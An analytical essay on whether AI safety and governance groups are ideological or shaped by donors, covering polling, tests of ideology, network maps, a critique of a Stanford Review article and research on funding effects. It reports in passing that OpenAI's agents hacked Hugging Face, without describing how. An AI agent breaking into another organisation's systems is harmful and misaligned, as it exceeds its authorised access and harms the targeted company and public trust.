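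If the group would warn with probability 0.8 either way, the reader's probability after the warning is 0.24 divided by 0.80, which is still 30 per cent. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued along these lines in a New York Times column that Singal criticises. He wrote that AI leaders who use apocalyptic language are talking as rationalists always talk, and have not necessarily seen evidence that others lack. If he is right about their habits, he has a good reason to give their language little weight, and Singal is wrong to treat the whole column as prejudice against odd people.

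But even if donors fully controlled the group, its warning would leave the reader's estimate of the danger at 30 per cent. A warning could lower that estimate only if the group were more likely to warn when the danger was absent. A critic who proved that donors dictated every safety report would have shown that readers can ignore the reports, but readers would still have to judge the danger from other evidence.

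The calculation also shows why independence matters. If a second group with the same 0.8 and 0.2 probabilities examines the danger for itself and also warns, the reader's estimate should rise from 63 to about 87 per cent. It should stay at 63 if the second group only repeats the first one's report. A list of prominent people who fear AI is therefore weaker evidence if most of them read the same few essays, even if none took any money.

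A reader cannot tell from a donor's name whether a group's false-alarm rate is 0.2 or 0.5, and would learn more from the group's past warnings and how often it has published reassuring results. In an editorial, The Economist credits effective altruists with repeatedly predicting how fast AI would progress, and says many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from their old blogs. That counts in their favour, but being right about fast progress does not make them right about catastrophe, and people who write enough scenarios will get some of them right. Reassurance should be treated with caution too. Singal notes that Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic.

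The discount mostly doesn't apply to evidence that readers can check for themselves, just as the hotel can send its own electrician to look at the wiring. Nobody has to trust a safety group to know that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because both companies disclosed it. In August 2026, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, led a letter asking Trump to investigate the hack with the help of independent auditors, according to a Washington Post report on the group's *in the news* page.

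Readers have some reason to discount Carson's opinion of OpenAI. He also co-founded Public First Action, and McHugh reported in November, in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*, that the group had received $40 million from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. But Carson was asking other people to establish the facts, and their findings would not depend on his honesty.

Checkable facts can still mislead if someone reports them selectively. If a group publishes every test in which a model misbehaved and none of the thousand in which it behaved well, each result may be accurate, but readers will think misbehaviour is far more common than it is. Some facts also cannot be checked. Singal reports that OpenAI restricted what METR could examine in its investigation of the hack, so outsiders still have to take part of the story on trust.

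### Did donors manufacture the public's distrust?

David Sacks's claim that donors' "propaganda money" turned Americans against AI is causal, so evidence can count for or against it. By September 2026 he was offering a somewhat different explanation. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the mood a "panic" and said political actors had an incentive to amplify fear in an election season. Politicians usually amplify fears that voters already have, so on this account donors' money explains less of the opposition to AI.

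Singer cites the Ipsos poll below, and Mowshowitz passes on the other results, two of them from the Democratic pollster David Shor.

| Date | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | US adults (Ipsos) | AI development needs to slow down | 66% |
| Autumn 2026 | Voters (Shor) | It is at least somewhat likely that AI will cost many people their jobs within five to ten years | 80% |
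| Autumn 2026 | Voters (Shor) | It is at least somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival | 64% |
| Autumn 2026 | Americans (national poll) | They favour slowing or stopping AI development | Nearly 80% |

The wording affects what these figures mean. A person who thinks extinction is a remote possibility might still call it "somewhat likely" that AI *could* pose a threat, so the 64 per cent probably includes many people who are only mildly worried. The question about jobs was about what AI *will* do, which is harder to agree with, yet more voters agreed. The later poll on slowing down also counted people who want AI development to stop, so the two results do not show a rise from 66 to nearly 80 per cent.

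It also matters who pays for a poll. The AI Policy Institute's polls reached Axios, Vox and many other outlets in 2023. Its founder told Matsakis that its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. A group that wants stricter rules can choose questions likely to produce support for them. Readers can partly guard against this by checking the wording of the questions, which is public even when the donors are anonymous.

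Shor's figures still support Adelstein's point that people worry more about their jobs than about extinction. But a majority of voters now say they take the threat of extinction seriously, so this fear is no longer confined to a small movement. That much is consistent with Sacks's theory.

The timing fits his theory less well. Two-thirds of Americans already wanted AI to slow down in March, before the Hugging Face hack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Shor found that the importance voters give to AI rose as much in one week after Coxon's post as in the whole previous year. Donors had been funding warnings for about a decade, and nothing suggests they spent far more that week.

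Donors may still have influenced how people understood these events. Talking Points Memo, citing a Wall Street Journal profile, notes that Coxon's formative years were in London's rationalist circles. Mowshowitz writes that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, came to fear extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares said he had planned to meet one member of Congress, but six came and asked how much time they had left. Open Philanthropy had funded Yudkowsky's institute. The hack and the resignation made lawmakers want answers, and some of the people ready to give them had worked for years in a donor-funded field. This is real influence over elite opinion, but much less than Sacks claims.

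Voters also care less about AI than either side tends to suggest. Even after the surge, Shor ranked it 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, and Mowshowitz himself suspects that the shift in opinion would look smaller after adjusting for how little weight voters give the subject. McHugh reports that many Democrats won in the 2026 midterms while campaigning against data centres and big technology companies, grievances that do not depend on believing in superintelligence. Politico's polling found that Americans barely distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, and that more of them think Amodei is a Republican than a Democrat. If the donors did pay for a campaign to make Anthropic look like the responsible company, it does not seem to have reached most voters.

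## Which tests make an organisation ideological

Critics who call an AI governance organisation ideological rarely explain how they decided. They rely on seven tests, and the same organisation can look ideological under one but not another.

- Self-description: what a group and its leaders call themselves. This picks out groups that state their beliefs openly. It misses groups with a reason to hide them, and people who sincerely think they have no ideology.
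- Source and share of funding: who pays, and how much of the budget. Grants show which donors like a group's work, but not whether the group changed anything to get them. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND came to roughly a twentieth of RAND's yearly revenue at most, whereas CSET depended on the same donor from the start. Even RAND's small share may have covered much of its work on advanced AI.
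- Staff history: where people worked, studied and volunteered before. It shows which ideas they have met and whom they know, but not what they think now. It can also support two stories at once. Irreplaceable, a campaign that recruits students for protests against AI, has a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. It also has veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. A critic could call it an effective altruist front or an offshoot of the climate movement.
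- Shared premises: the beliefs that a group's arguments depend on. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, lists traits of effective altruists, such as valuing a life equally wherever in the world it is. This test can find an ideology in a group that denies having one. But a Catholic missionary might agree with that premise and with nothing else effective altruists believe.
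- Predictable conclusions: whether a reader can guess the recommendation before opening the report. Good evidence makes conclusions predictable too, as when a cancer charity warns against smoking. And if nine groups in ten favour some disclosure rule, anyone who always guesses "in favour" will be right nine times in ten without knowing anything about ideology.
- Resistance to contrary evidence: whether a group changes its view when the facts go against it. Only this test bears directly on the critical sense of "ideological". It is also the hardest to run, because critics and defenders must first agree that the facts did go against the group.
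- Partisan alignment: which party's politicians a group helps, advises or hires from. It catches groups that work for a party, and misses beliefs that divide both parties.

### Eight organisations compared

An empty cell in the table means that no documented fact was at hand, not that the group passed the test.

| Organisation | Self-description | Funding | Staff history | Premises | Conclusions | Contrary evidence | Party |
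|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Nonpartisan research; extinction is "not the lens" for its AI work | $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 | Chief executive Jason Matheny is a prominent effective altruist | | Matheny backed licences for advanced AI | | Helped the Biden White House; now works on parts of Trump's AI plan |
| CSET | University research institute | $97 million from Open Philanthropy by 2021 | Matheny was founding director | | 2025 framework merges 52 existing reports | | |
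| Center for AI Safety | Works to reduce large-scale risks from AI | Tallinn's fund recommended $289,000 in 2025 | One employee is also a strategist for Irreplaceable | AI could cause human extinction | Sister group co-sponsored California's SB 1047 | | |
| AI Now Institute | Policy research on AI | $500,000 from Humanity AI | Leaders advised the Federal Trade Commission under Biden | Technology companies have too much power | | | |
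| Foundation for American Innovation | | Tallinn's fund recommended $777,000 in 2025 | | | | | Right of centre |
| Heritage Foundation | Conservative | | Recruited Horizon fellows | Free enterprise, limited government, traditional values | | | Led Project 2025, a plan for a conservative president |
| Build American AI | | Need not name its donors | | | Its network opposes strict AI rules | | Its network backs candidates of both parties |
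| METR | Tests AI systems for dangerous abilities | Tallinn's fund recommended $548,000 in 2025 | Founder started a student effective altruism society | | | Published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down | |

The Center for AI Safety, the Foundation for American Innovation and METR fall into the same group if the test is funding, since Tallinn's fund supports all three. If the test is party, the Foundation for American Innovation is closer to Heritage than to the other two. Heritage states its ideology more openly than any other group here, yet it has recruited Horizon fellows, so a critic who counts placements as ties could add it to the effective altruist network. A critic who looks only for such ties would miss AI Now, which has a definite view of corporate power. The funding test fails for Build American AI because its donors can stay anonymous, but anyone who knows its network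 can guess what it will recommend.

RAND and CSET look alike by staff history because Matheny has led both, but it would be hard to predict CSET's publications from that. CSET's *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into one framework for organisations that want to adopt AI. A company that opposes new AI laws could still use it. However, one report is a small sample of an institute's work.

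The column on contrary evidence has only one entry, for METR, although the accusation that these groups ignore evidence depends on that column. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers expected the tools to make them faster, but the tools made them 19 per cent slower. A group determined to exaggerate the power of AI would have had a reason to withhold that result.

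The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, is a second case. It asked experts which of three scenarios would best match AI progress, then reported their answers for the fastest one as the probability that it would happen. A commenter under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the pseudonymous critic titotal, recalls that the institute quickly accepted an objection to this. The institute also revised the report to correct a second error, though this took several attempts and titotal's help. Correcting a survey is much easier than giving up the belief that AI is dangerous, so neither case shows how these groups would respond to evidence against their basic premises.

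### What organisations call themselves

Anthropic's leaders have made the best-known denials. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", referring to effective altruism, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo quote both and add that Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

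These denials can all be literally true. Effective altruism has no leader or official spokesperson, and an attendee at its New York conference in October told AFP, in the article Khaleej Times carried, that it was "values-based" and not "identity-based". Nobody can resign or be expelled from such a movement. Denying the label therefore doesn't settle whether someone accepts the movement's ideas, which is what the dispute is mostly about.

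The evidence on whether Anthropic's leaders share the ideas of effective altruism is mixed. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a tenth of one's income, and he wrote a guest post for GiveWell. That places him close to the movement in its early years, though a promise to give to charity doesn't commit anyone to a view about AI. Daniela Amodei has since compared her position to that of people who overlap with a political ideology in some ways but have no political affiliation. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thinks the company is far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but far less close than the movement's own organisations.

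Anthropic's leaders also had reasons to avoid the label whatever they believed. Sam Bankman-Fried had made it embarrassing, the White House was attacking it, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. If they would have denied it in any case, the denial is weak evidence of what they believed. But people can also honestly avoid a label because others will misunderstand it. A contributor to *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the movement to Christianity. A liberal Episcopalian talking to someone who knows only Mormons may hesitate to say "I'm a Christian", since the listener will picture the wrong church.

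Critics often answer a denial by finding an old account on the same forum. That doesn't settle the matter either, because anyone can open an account, including people who want to argue with effective altruists. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote technological progress, posted there in 2021 to explain where he disagreed, and told readers he was not an altruist. An account opened in 2014 shows that its owner was curious about the movement then. The person's posts, and whether their current work relies on the same ideas, would be much better evidence.

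Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving raises similar questions about a whole organisation. Its communications director gave the official reasons in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The organisation now advised many donors, but outsiders still saw it as another name for Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" no longer fitted as well because the organisation had stopped publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. The leadership team discussed the change in February 2025 and then hired a naming agency. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Cari Tuna also said the new name marked the move to many donors.

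The official account never mentions effective altruism. The organisation really was directing other donors' money by 2025, but it may also have wanted to avoid an association that any communications director would by then have known was damaging. If the announcement was meant to hide an ideology, it did so poorly. It repeats that the organisation picks causes that are important, neglected and tractable, that people matter equally wherever they were born, and that the suffering of animals counts, all of which most effective altruists would endorse.

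The announcement also says that each of the organisation's funds now has its own page with a selection of featured grants, replacing the central database. This makes the funding test harder to apply, whatever the reason for the change.

Alexander Berger keeps some distance from the movement's name, but Coefficient Giving's premises and grants remain close to the movement. His remark about the label's "baggage" sounds like a break with the movement when quoted alone, but in the rest of the answer, which Ben Smith published, he said that the goal of using reason and evidence to help others still appealed to him and was "pretty core" to Coefficient Giving's work. He added that the organisation funds much of the movement's infrastructure. In the same interview, he described a "utilitarian-ish view" behind its grants for farm animals.

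### Why shared links are so common

Weiss-Blatt, DataRepublican and others have drawn maps that connect organisations through donors, employees and other ties. The maps look damning partly because a few facts can produce many lines between organisations.

Suppose a field has 50 groups and one donor funds 30 of them. The chance that two groups picked at random both receive that donor's money is

$$\frac{30}{50} \times \frac{29}{49} \approx 0.355$$

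or about 35 per cent. The 50 groups form 1,225 possible pairs, and 435 of these share the donor. A map would show 435 lines, all of which come from the single fact that the donor supports 30 groups. If the donor added ten more grants, the number of lines would rise to 780, even if none of the groups had ever spoken to each other.

Indirect links are more common still. Suppose any two of the 50 groups have a one in five chance of a direct tie, such as a shared donor or a former employee, and that the ties are independent. Two groups might also have a tie to the same third group. For any one of the other 48 groups, the chance of that is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The chance that two groups have neither a direct tie nor a common neighbour is therefore

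$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.04)^{48} \approx 0.11$$

A researcher could connect 89 per cent of all pairs of people in two steps or fewer. Real ties cluster, so the true figure for a given field would differ, but in a small profession most people are within a few steps of most others. More data does not help to establish coordination, because 25 gigabytes of documents will contain more ties than five gigabytes whether or not anyone coordinated.

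A map could still provide evidence if its maker decided in advance which ties count and searched for them equally hard among groups on both sides. Readers could then see whether groups that called for slower AI development had many more ties than groups that opposed a slowdown, which a map of only one side can't show.

### The Stanford Review's map

In October 2026 The Stanford Review used such links to support its claim of a planned campaign for an AI slowdown. Its article starts with the Hugging Face hack in July, then covers two bills in Congress, a letter from AI company employees and an investigation of the hack, and ends with Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay in September. Some of the links are sound, but at least two are wrong.

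The article's worst error is calling Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, a "fellow effective altruist". It links the employees' letter to effective altruism partly through Steven Adler, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards who helped to organise the letter and who, according to the article, "worked at" Crawford's institute. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange about how effective altruism and progress studies differ, Crawford writes, "I am neither a utilitarian nor an altruist." He thinks a person should save the drowning child in Singer's thought experiment but need not make the same sacrifice for poor strangers abroad. He also opposes licences for training runs and any new agency whose approval AI systems would need before release.

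Adler was a writing fellow at the Roots of Progress Institute, not an employee in the usual sense. The institute announced him as one of 31 fellows for 2025, and it picks its fellows from several hundred applicants a year, according to its page on *The Roots of Progress Fellowship*. The letter is therefore linked to a critic of effective altruism through a writing course. A simpler explanation for Adler's part in the letter is his own work. In the institute's profile, *Steven Adler*, he says that he led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities and now writes about how to avoid AI catastrophes.

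The article also mentions that Adler gave money in April to the Jobs and Democracy PAC. The PAC gets most of its funds from Public First, which gets most of its money from Anthropic, a competitor of Adler's former employer. His private donation suggests that he already supported AI regulation three months before the hack, but not that Anthropic had anything to do with the letter.

The article's second clear mistake is to say that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. It says he founded and now leads both the institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both give to Encode AI, the other nonprofit behind the letter. Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive, Max Tegmark as founder and chair, and Tallinn as a board member. Tallinn was one of five founders, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. He still has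 a substantial connection to Encode through his board seat at one donor and his main say over grants at the other. But the article treats two donors with different leaders as if one man led both, which makes Encode's support look more concentrated than it is.

Page Hedley, also a leader of Guidelight, has firmer ties to effective altruism. Hedley spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025 and advises the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the article, Longview once received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. FTX collapsed more than a year before Hedley joined Longview, so the grant is irrelevant to Hedley.

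The letter was milder than the article implies. According to Criminal Law Library Blog's *Pacing the Frontier*, its signatories wanted governments to help develop technical and institutional means of keeping future advances under human oversight, and did not ask for a halt to AI research. The article's figure of 1,300 signatories on 28 July also looks too high and is probably a later total, since a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134, of whom 267 are anonymous.

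The article cites two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. US law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates, so such rankings normally combine gifts from employees and from the company's political committee. The rankings show that people at Anthropic wanted these two men in Congress. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one, which suggests that he was working on the subject before the hack.

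The people who investigated the hack have the strongest ties on the map. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025, according to grant records that TNW cites, and Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, used to work for Coefficient Giving, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015. These facts show that the investigators came from a community that had expected AI systems to misbehave, and they are a fair reason to question METR's independence. The article disputes none of the findings in the investigators' 91-page report. It also lists old housemates, a marriage and past relationships, which have no bearing on those findings.

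The best evidence of planning is the timing of Coxon's announcement. The Stanford Review reports that the Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. The account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three others, including Encode's general counsel, reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly prepared the announcement with a newspaper, and some people in the field probably knew it was coming. Whistleblowers and politicians often announce things this way. The timing doesn't show that the earlier letter, bills or investigation were part of the same plan. To show that, the writers would need messages, a shared schedule or a participant willing to describe the plan. They have none of these, and their sequence starts with a hack that no one on the map caused.

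### Placing organisations from left to right

Political scientists have more systematic ways to measure ideology. Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, counted how often members of Congress cited various think tanks and advocacy groups in speeches. Each member already had a score based on their votes, from 0 for the most conservative to 100 for the most liberal. An organisation's score, in its simplest form, is the average score of the members who cite it with approval. If a senator with a score of 90 cites a think tank three times and a senator with a score of 10 cites it once, the think tank gets

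$$\frac{3 \times 90 + 1 \times 10}{4} = 70$$

and counts as fairly liberal.

The method does not depend on what an organisation calls itself, and anyone can repeat the count, but some of its results were strange. RAND scored about 60, putting it to the left of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), at about 50. RAND employees told Groseclose and Milyo that the institute's more conservative scholars tended to work on military subjects. Some of those studies were classified or very technical, so politicians cited RAND's domestic studies more. The ACLU looked moderate because conservatives, above all Senator Mitch McConnell, kept quoting its objections to a campaign finance law. The scores reflect which politicians find an organisation useful on the subjects Congress is debating.

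A second method uses political donations. In *Mapping the Ideological Marketplace*, Adam Bonica (2014) assumed that people tend to give to candidates whose views are close to their own, and used millions of donations to estimate the positions of donors and candidates together on one scale. A researcher can place an organisation on that scale by averaging the positions of the employees who donate. This works better for a large university than for an evaluator with a few dozen staff, most of whom may never have given to a candidate. The method also measures employees' politics in general. Luke Muehlhauser has remarked that most people in AI governance are personally left of centre, which suggests that many groups would score as liberal. But a Democrat can recommend a safety test for reasons unrelated to the party.

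More fundamentally, opinions about AI risk do not match positions on the liberal-conservative scale. Suppose a liberal with a score of 90 and a conservative with a score of 10 both want strict rules for advanced AI and both cite the Center for AI Safety, giving it a score of 50. If another such pair opposes strict rules and both cite Build American AI, that group also gets a score of 50. The method would give the same score to two groups that want opposite laws, and an outsider might conclude that both were moderate. The donation method has the same weakness, since gifts to Lieu and Obernolte would largely cancel out.

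Support for government action on AI crosses party lines in the United States. Bipartisan legislation from the summer of 2026 could let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. David Shor's polling, reported by Mowshowitz, found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even after the pollsters mentioned the risk from China. The Future of Life Institute employs one person for outreach to trade unions and another for outreach to religious groups. Signatories to a declaration it promoted in March 2026 include the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the Congress of Christian Leaders, according to Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled reference site. Hostility to effective altruism also crosses party lines. A Democratic donor with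 money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy".

Adding a second scale, from "worried about present harms" to "worried about extinction", would be of limited help. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that people disagree about many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies gain from talk of extinction, and whether freely available models are dangerous. Someone's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the rest. The two supposed camps also both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same rules.

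Bristow and colleagues worry that labels can create the division they are meant to describe. When people sort all opinions into two hostile groups, they lose what the paper calls "surprising validators", people who persuade others because nobody expected them to agree. A Republican who warns about AI may change more Republican minds than a Berkeley researcher could. If Trump's allies convince conservatives that AI safety belongs to the left, such Republicans may stop speaking up. The left-right scale would then fit the subject much better than it does now.

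Looking at premises avoids some of these problems and also works for governments. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Genevieve Smith (2026) examines the policy framework the White House released in March. The framework warns against "ideological agendas" in AI, but Smith thinks it rests on its own assumptions that AI is neutral, that markets judge fairly and that technological progress is inevitable. Part of her evidence is what the framework leaves out, including algorithmic bias and most of data privacy. That part is weak, because the same reasoning would make a safety group ideological whenever it wrote about extinction and left out bias. Her quotations are better evidence, such as the remark by David Sacks, one of the framework's main architects, that trying to stop technology was like "ordering the tides to stop".

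People on both sides hold that belief. In his exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, Crawford says effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, while his own movement thinks it is fragile and could easily stall. Collier replies that many effective altruists think society can steer which technologies arrive first. If Crawford is even partly right, Sacks agrees with many of the people he attacks about whether technology can be stopped, but disagrees with them about how dangerous it will be.

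## Whether money changes positions or finds groups that already agree

Grant records show who paid a group, but not what the group would have published without the money. A donor's views and a grantee's reports can match for at least six reasons, and in several cases nobody changes their mind. Researchers have looked for the effect of donors' money in medicine, climate politics, federal regulation and the civil rights movement. Their studies are not about AI governance organisations, but they show what kind of evidence can distinguish between these explanations.

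### How a grant can matter

The simplest possibility is that a donor tells a group what to say. In 2019 several nonprofits gave written testimony in favour of a bailout for FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt Ohio power company that had links to their funding. Metadata showed that a lobbyist for the company had created all the testimony files. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) collects this case and many others from journalists, watchdogs and court records.

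A group can also censor itself to keep a grant, without the donor asking for this or finding out. Peabody Coal often gave money to the St Louis branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, until the branch criticised fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch's president asked about a missing grant, the company replied that "we only give money to our friends". Any other branch that heard about this could infer that criticising a donor might lose it grants.

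Under selection, the donor looks for people who already agree. An internal budget of the Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charity, listed how most of the foundation's grants for 1994 would benefit Mobil. One recommended grant was $15,000 for a research station in Bermuda. The budget described one scientist's findings there as "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities", so Mobil had no need to change them.

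Money can also help allies do more. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) ask why lobbyists spend most of their effort on members of Congress who already support them and mostly avoid opponents, which makes little sense if their job is to buy votes or change minds. They argue that lobbyists give their allies information, political advice and labour. A legislator cares about more issues than her staff can handle, so she does more on the issues where she gets help, without changing her opinions. The Horizon fellowship works in much the same way when it provides a specialist to a senator who already wants to regulate AI.

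Groups whose views appeal to no donor may close or never open. Suppose one think tank supports AI licences and another opposes them, and each publishes ten reports a year. A donor then pays the first to publish 30. The share of reports in favour of licences rises from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{30}{30 + 10} = 75\%$$

If the second think tank then runs out of money, the share rises to 100 per cent. Neither think tank has changed its position, but a legislator who reads whatever she is sent will think that the experts now agree.

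A donor can slowly redirect a movement by paying for one part of its agenda and not another. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis calls this "movement capture". The movement's members may keep the same opinions, but they spend their time on different issues.

These explanations predict different things when a grant begins or ends.

| Explanation | When a grant begins | When a grant ends |
|---|---|---|
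| Instruction | The group adopts the donor's position, sometimes in the donor's words. | The group may drop the position. |
| Self-censorship | Criticism of the donor and unwelcome findings become rarer, perhaps while the group is still applying. | They return, unless the group hopes for another grant. |
| Selection | Positions stay the same. | Positions stay the same. |
| Subsidy | The group publishes more, with the same positions. | The group publishes less, with the same positions. |
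| Survival | A group that would have closed stays open. | The group closes, and its view becomes rarer in the field. |
| Redirection | Over several years, the group moves towards the donor's favourite subjects. | The group may return to its old subjects if it still has staff who know them. |

The same grant can both result from existing agreement and influence what a group says. A donor may choose a group because they agree on nine points out of ten, and the group may then keep quiet about the tenth.

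Evidence that donors fund groups that agree with them does not show whether the money changed those groups' positions. Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, warns that researchers cannot learn much about how lobbying works from whether lobbyists approach friends or opponents. For example, a politician may look like a company's friend because of favours the company did her years ago. Similarly, a think tank that has depended on one donor for a decade may look like a natural ally because it has gradually adapted to the donor's views. To distinguish adaptation from prior agreement, a researcher needs to know what the think tank said before the first grant.

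### What nonprofits say after a company's gift

Bertrand and her colleagues had this kind of information for American companies. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite public comments and consider them before it decides. Both companies and nonprofits comment, and an official may take a bank's argument more seriously if a charity for poor families makes it too.

The five economists matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from the foundations of large companies. Their sample had 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received such a gift and commented at least once. The economists estimated that companies gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as the companies did, nearly half of what the companies spent lobbying the same agencies.

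They first tested whether a company and a nonprofit were more likely to comment on the same rule in the year of a gift or the year after it. For all possible pairs, this happened in 0.175 per cent of cases a year. A recent gift went with an increase of 1.167 percentage points, but this figure mixes influence with selection. A drug company gives to health charities, and both comment on health rules whether or not money changes hands. So they compared each pair with itself in other years, and the increase fell to 0.133 points. Relative to the average rate, that is

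$$\frac{0.133}{0.175} \approx 76\%$$

which is still large. But 0.133 is only about 11 per cent of 1.167. Most of the original link therefore came from lasting features of the pairs, such as their size and the subjects they both worked on. A critic who looked only at who funds whom would have overstated the effect of a new gift almost ninefold.

The timing supports the idea that the gifts mattered. In the strictest version of the test, gifts made in the year after a comment were not linked to commenting on the same rule. If companies and charities had just grown interested in the same subjects at about the same time, later gifts should have been linked too.

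It is less clear that the gifts changed what nonprofits said. Bertrand and colleagues used software that compares the words in two documents to measure how similar the comments were. After a recent gift, a nonprofit's comment was closer to the company's than was usual for that pair, by 0.061 of a standard deviation. With a standard error of 0.035, the 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$0.061 \pm 1.96 \times 0.035 \approx -0.008 \text{ to } 0.130$$

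so the data are also compatible with no change at all. A looser comparison, which did not hold the pair constant, gave a more certain result of 0.047, but it lets selection back in.

They also checked whether comments with similar wording expressed opposite opinions, by counting the negative words in each comment as a rough sign of how hostile it was to the rule. Gift recipients were neither closer to their donors in tone nor further from them than other nonprofits were. A word count is a crude measure of opinion, but it might have detected some change if gifts regularly turned a company's opponents into supporters. The study is much better evidence that gifts affect whether nonprofits comment than that gifts affect their opinions.

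The companies seem to have benefited, whatever the mechanism. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 0.16 of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment. Among agencies that usually name commenters, the discussion also cited the company about a third more often. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbyists barely changed these results, although the economists could not observe every conversation between a company and an official.

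Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for their findings. In one, companies use donations to buy charities' comments. In the other, a company notices that a charity already agrees with it about a coming rule and gives it money in time for it to comment. The researchers think such precise timing is somewhat unlikely but cannot rule it out. The second explanation is more innocent, but the gift can still mislead an official who doesn't know about it. The official counts the charity and the company as two independent opinions, when the charity might have stayed silent without the company's money.

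Some cases are hard to explain as funders choosing groups that already agreed with them. Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several parts of the United States. It dropped the campaign in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009. A church leader in Cleveland had expressed concerns about a power company's plan, and members of the congregation had marched against it. In 2016, the company's foundation gave the church $100,000, and the leader was the first to sign a letter supporting the plan. The NAACP's Florida conference filed comments copied word for word from the lobbying material of a power company that had given it $225,000. Its director later said it had been clear that the organisation had to support the companies if it wanted the money.

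These cases show that donors can buy a reversal, but not how often they do, because journalists and lawyers look for scandals. Most of the groups also did not specialise in the rules they discussed. A homeless shelter risks little by supporting a telephone merger, whereas a research institute that reverses its main conclusion risks its reputation. The economists found that nonprofits focused on research or policy commented more often than others, but that a gift was less likely to prompt them to comment. The difference in their response to gifts was marginally significant at best, so it is only weak evidence that donors have less influence over think tanks.

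### Comparisons between funded and other work

Medicine has far more studies of funding than politics does, though most compare sponsored research with other research at one point in time. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined evidence from 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

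Selection could explain part of this gap. A company that knows its products well may pay to test only the promising ones, and honest trials of better drugs will have better results. But the review also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. A good choice of drugs cannot easily explain conclusions that the results don't support. This finding comes from only six papers, but it is some of the clearest evidence of bias in the review because it compares each study's conclusions with its own data.

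Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. The bias must therefore enter in ways these checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can affect a study, including the choice of question, the design, the analysis, which results are published and how they are described. A trial that compares a new drug with too small a dose of an old one can be perfectly blinded and still make the new drug look better than it is. A think tank's report could likewise mislead without containing any errors if its researchers studied only the policy their donor likes.

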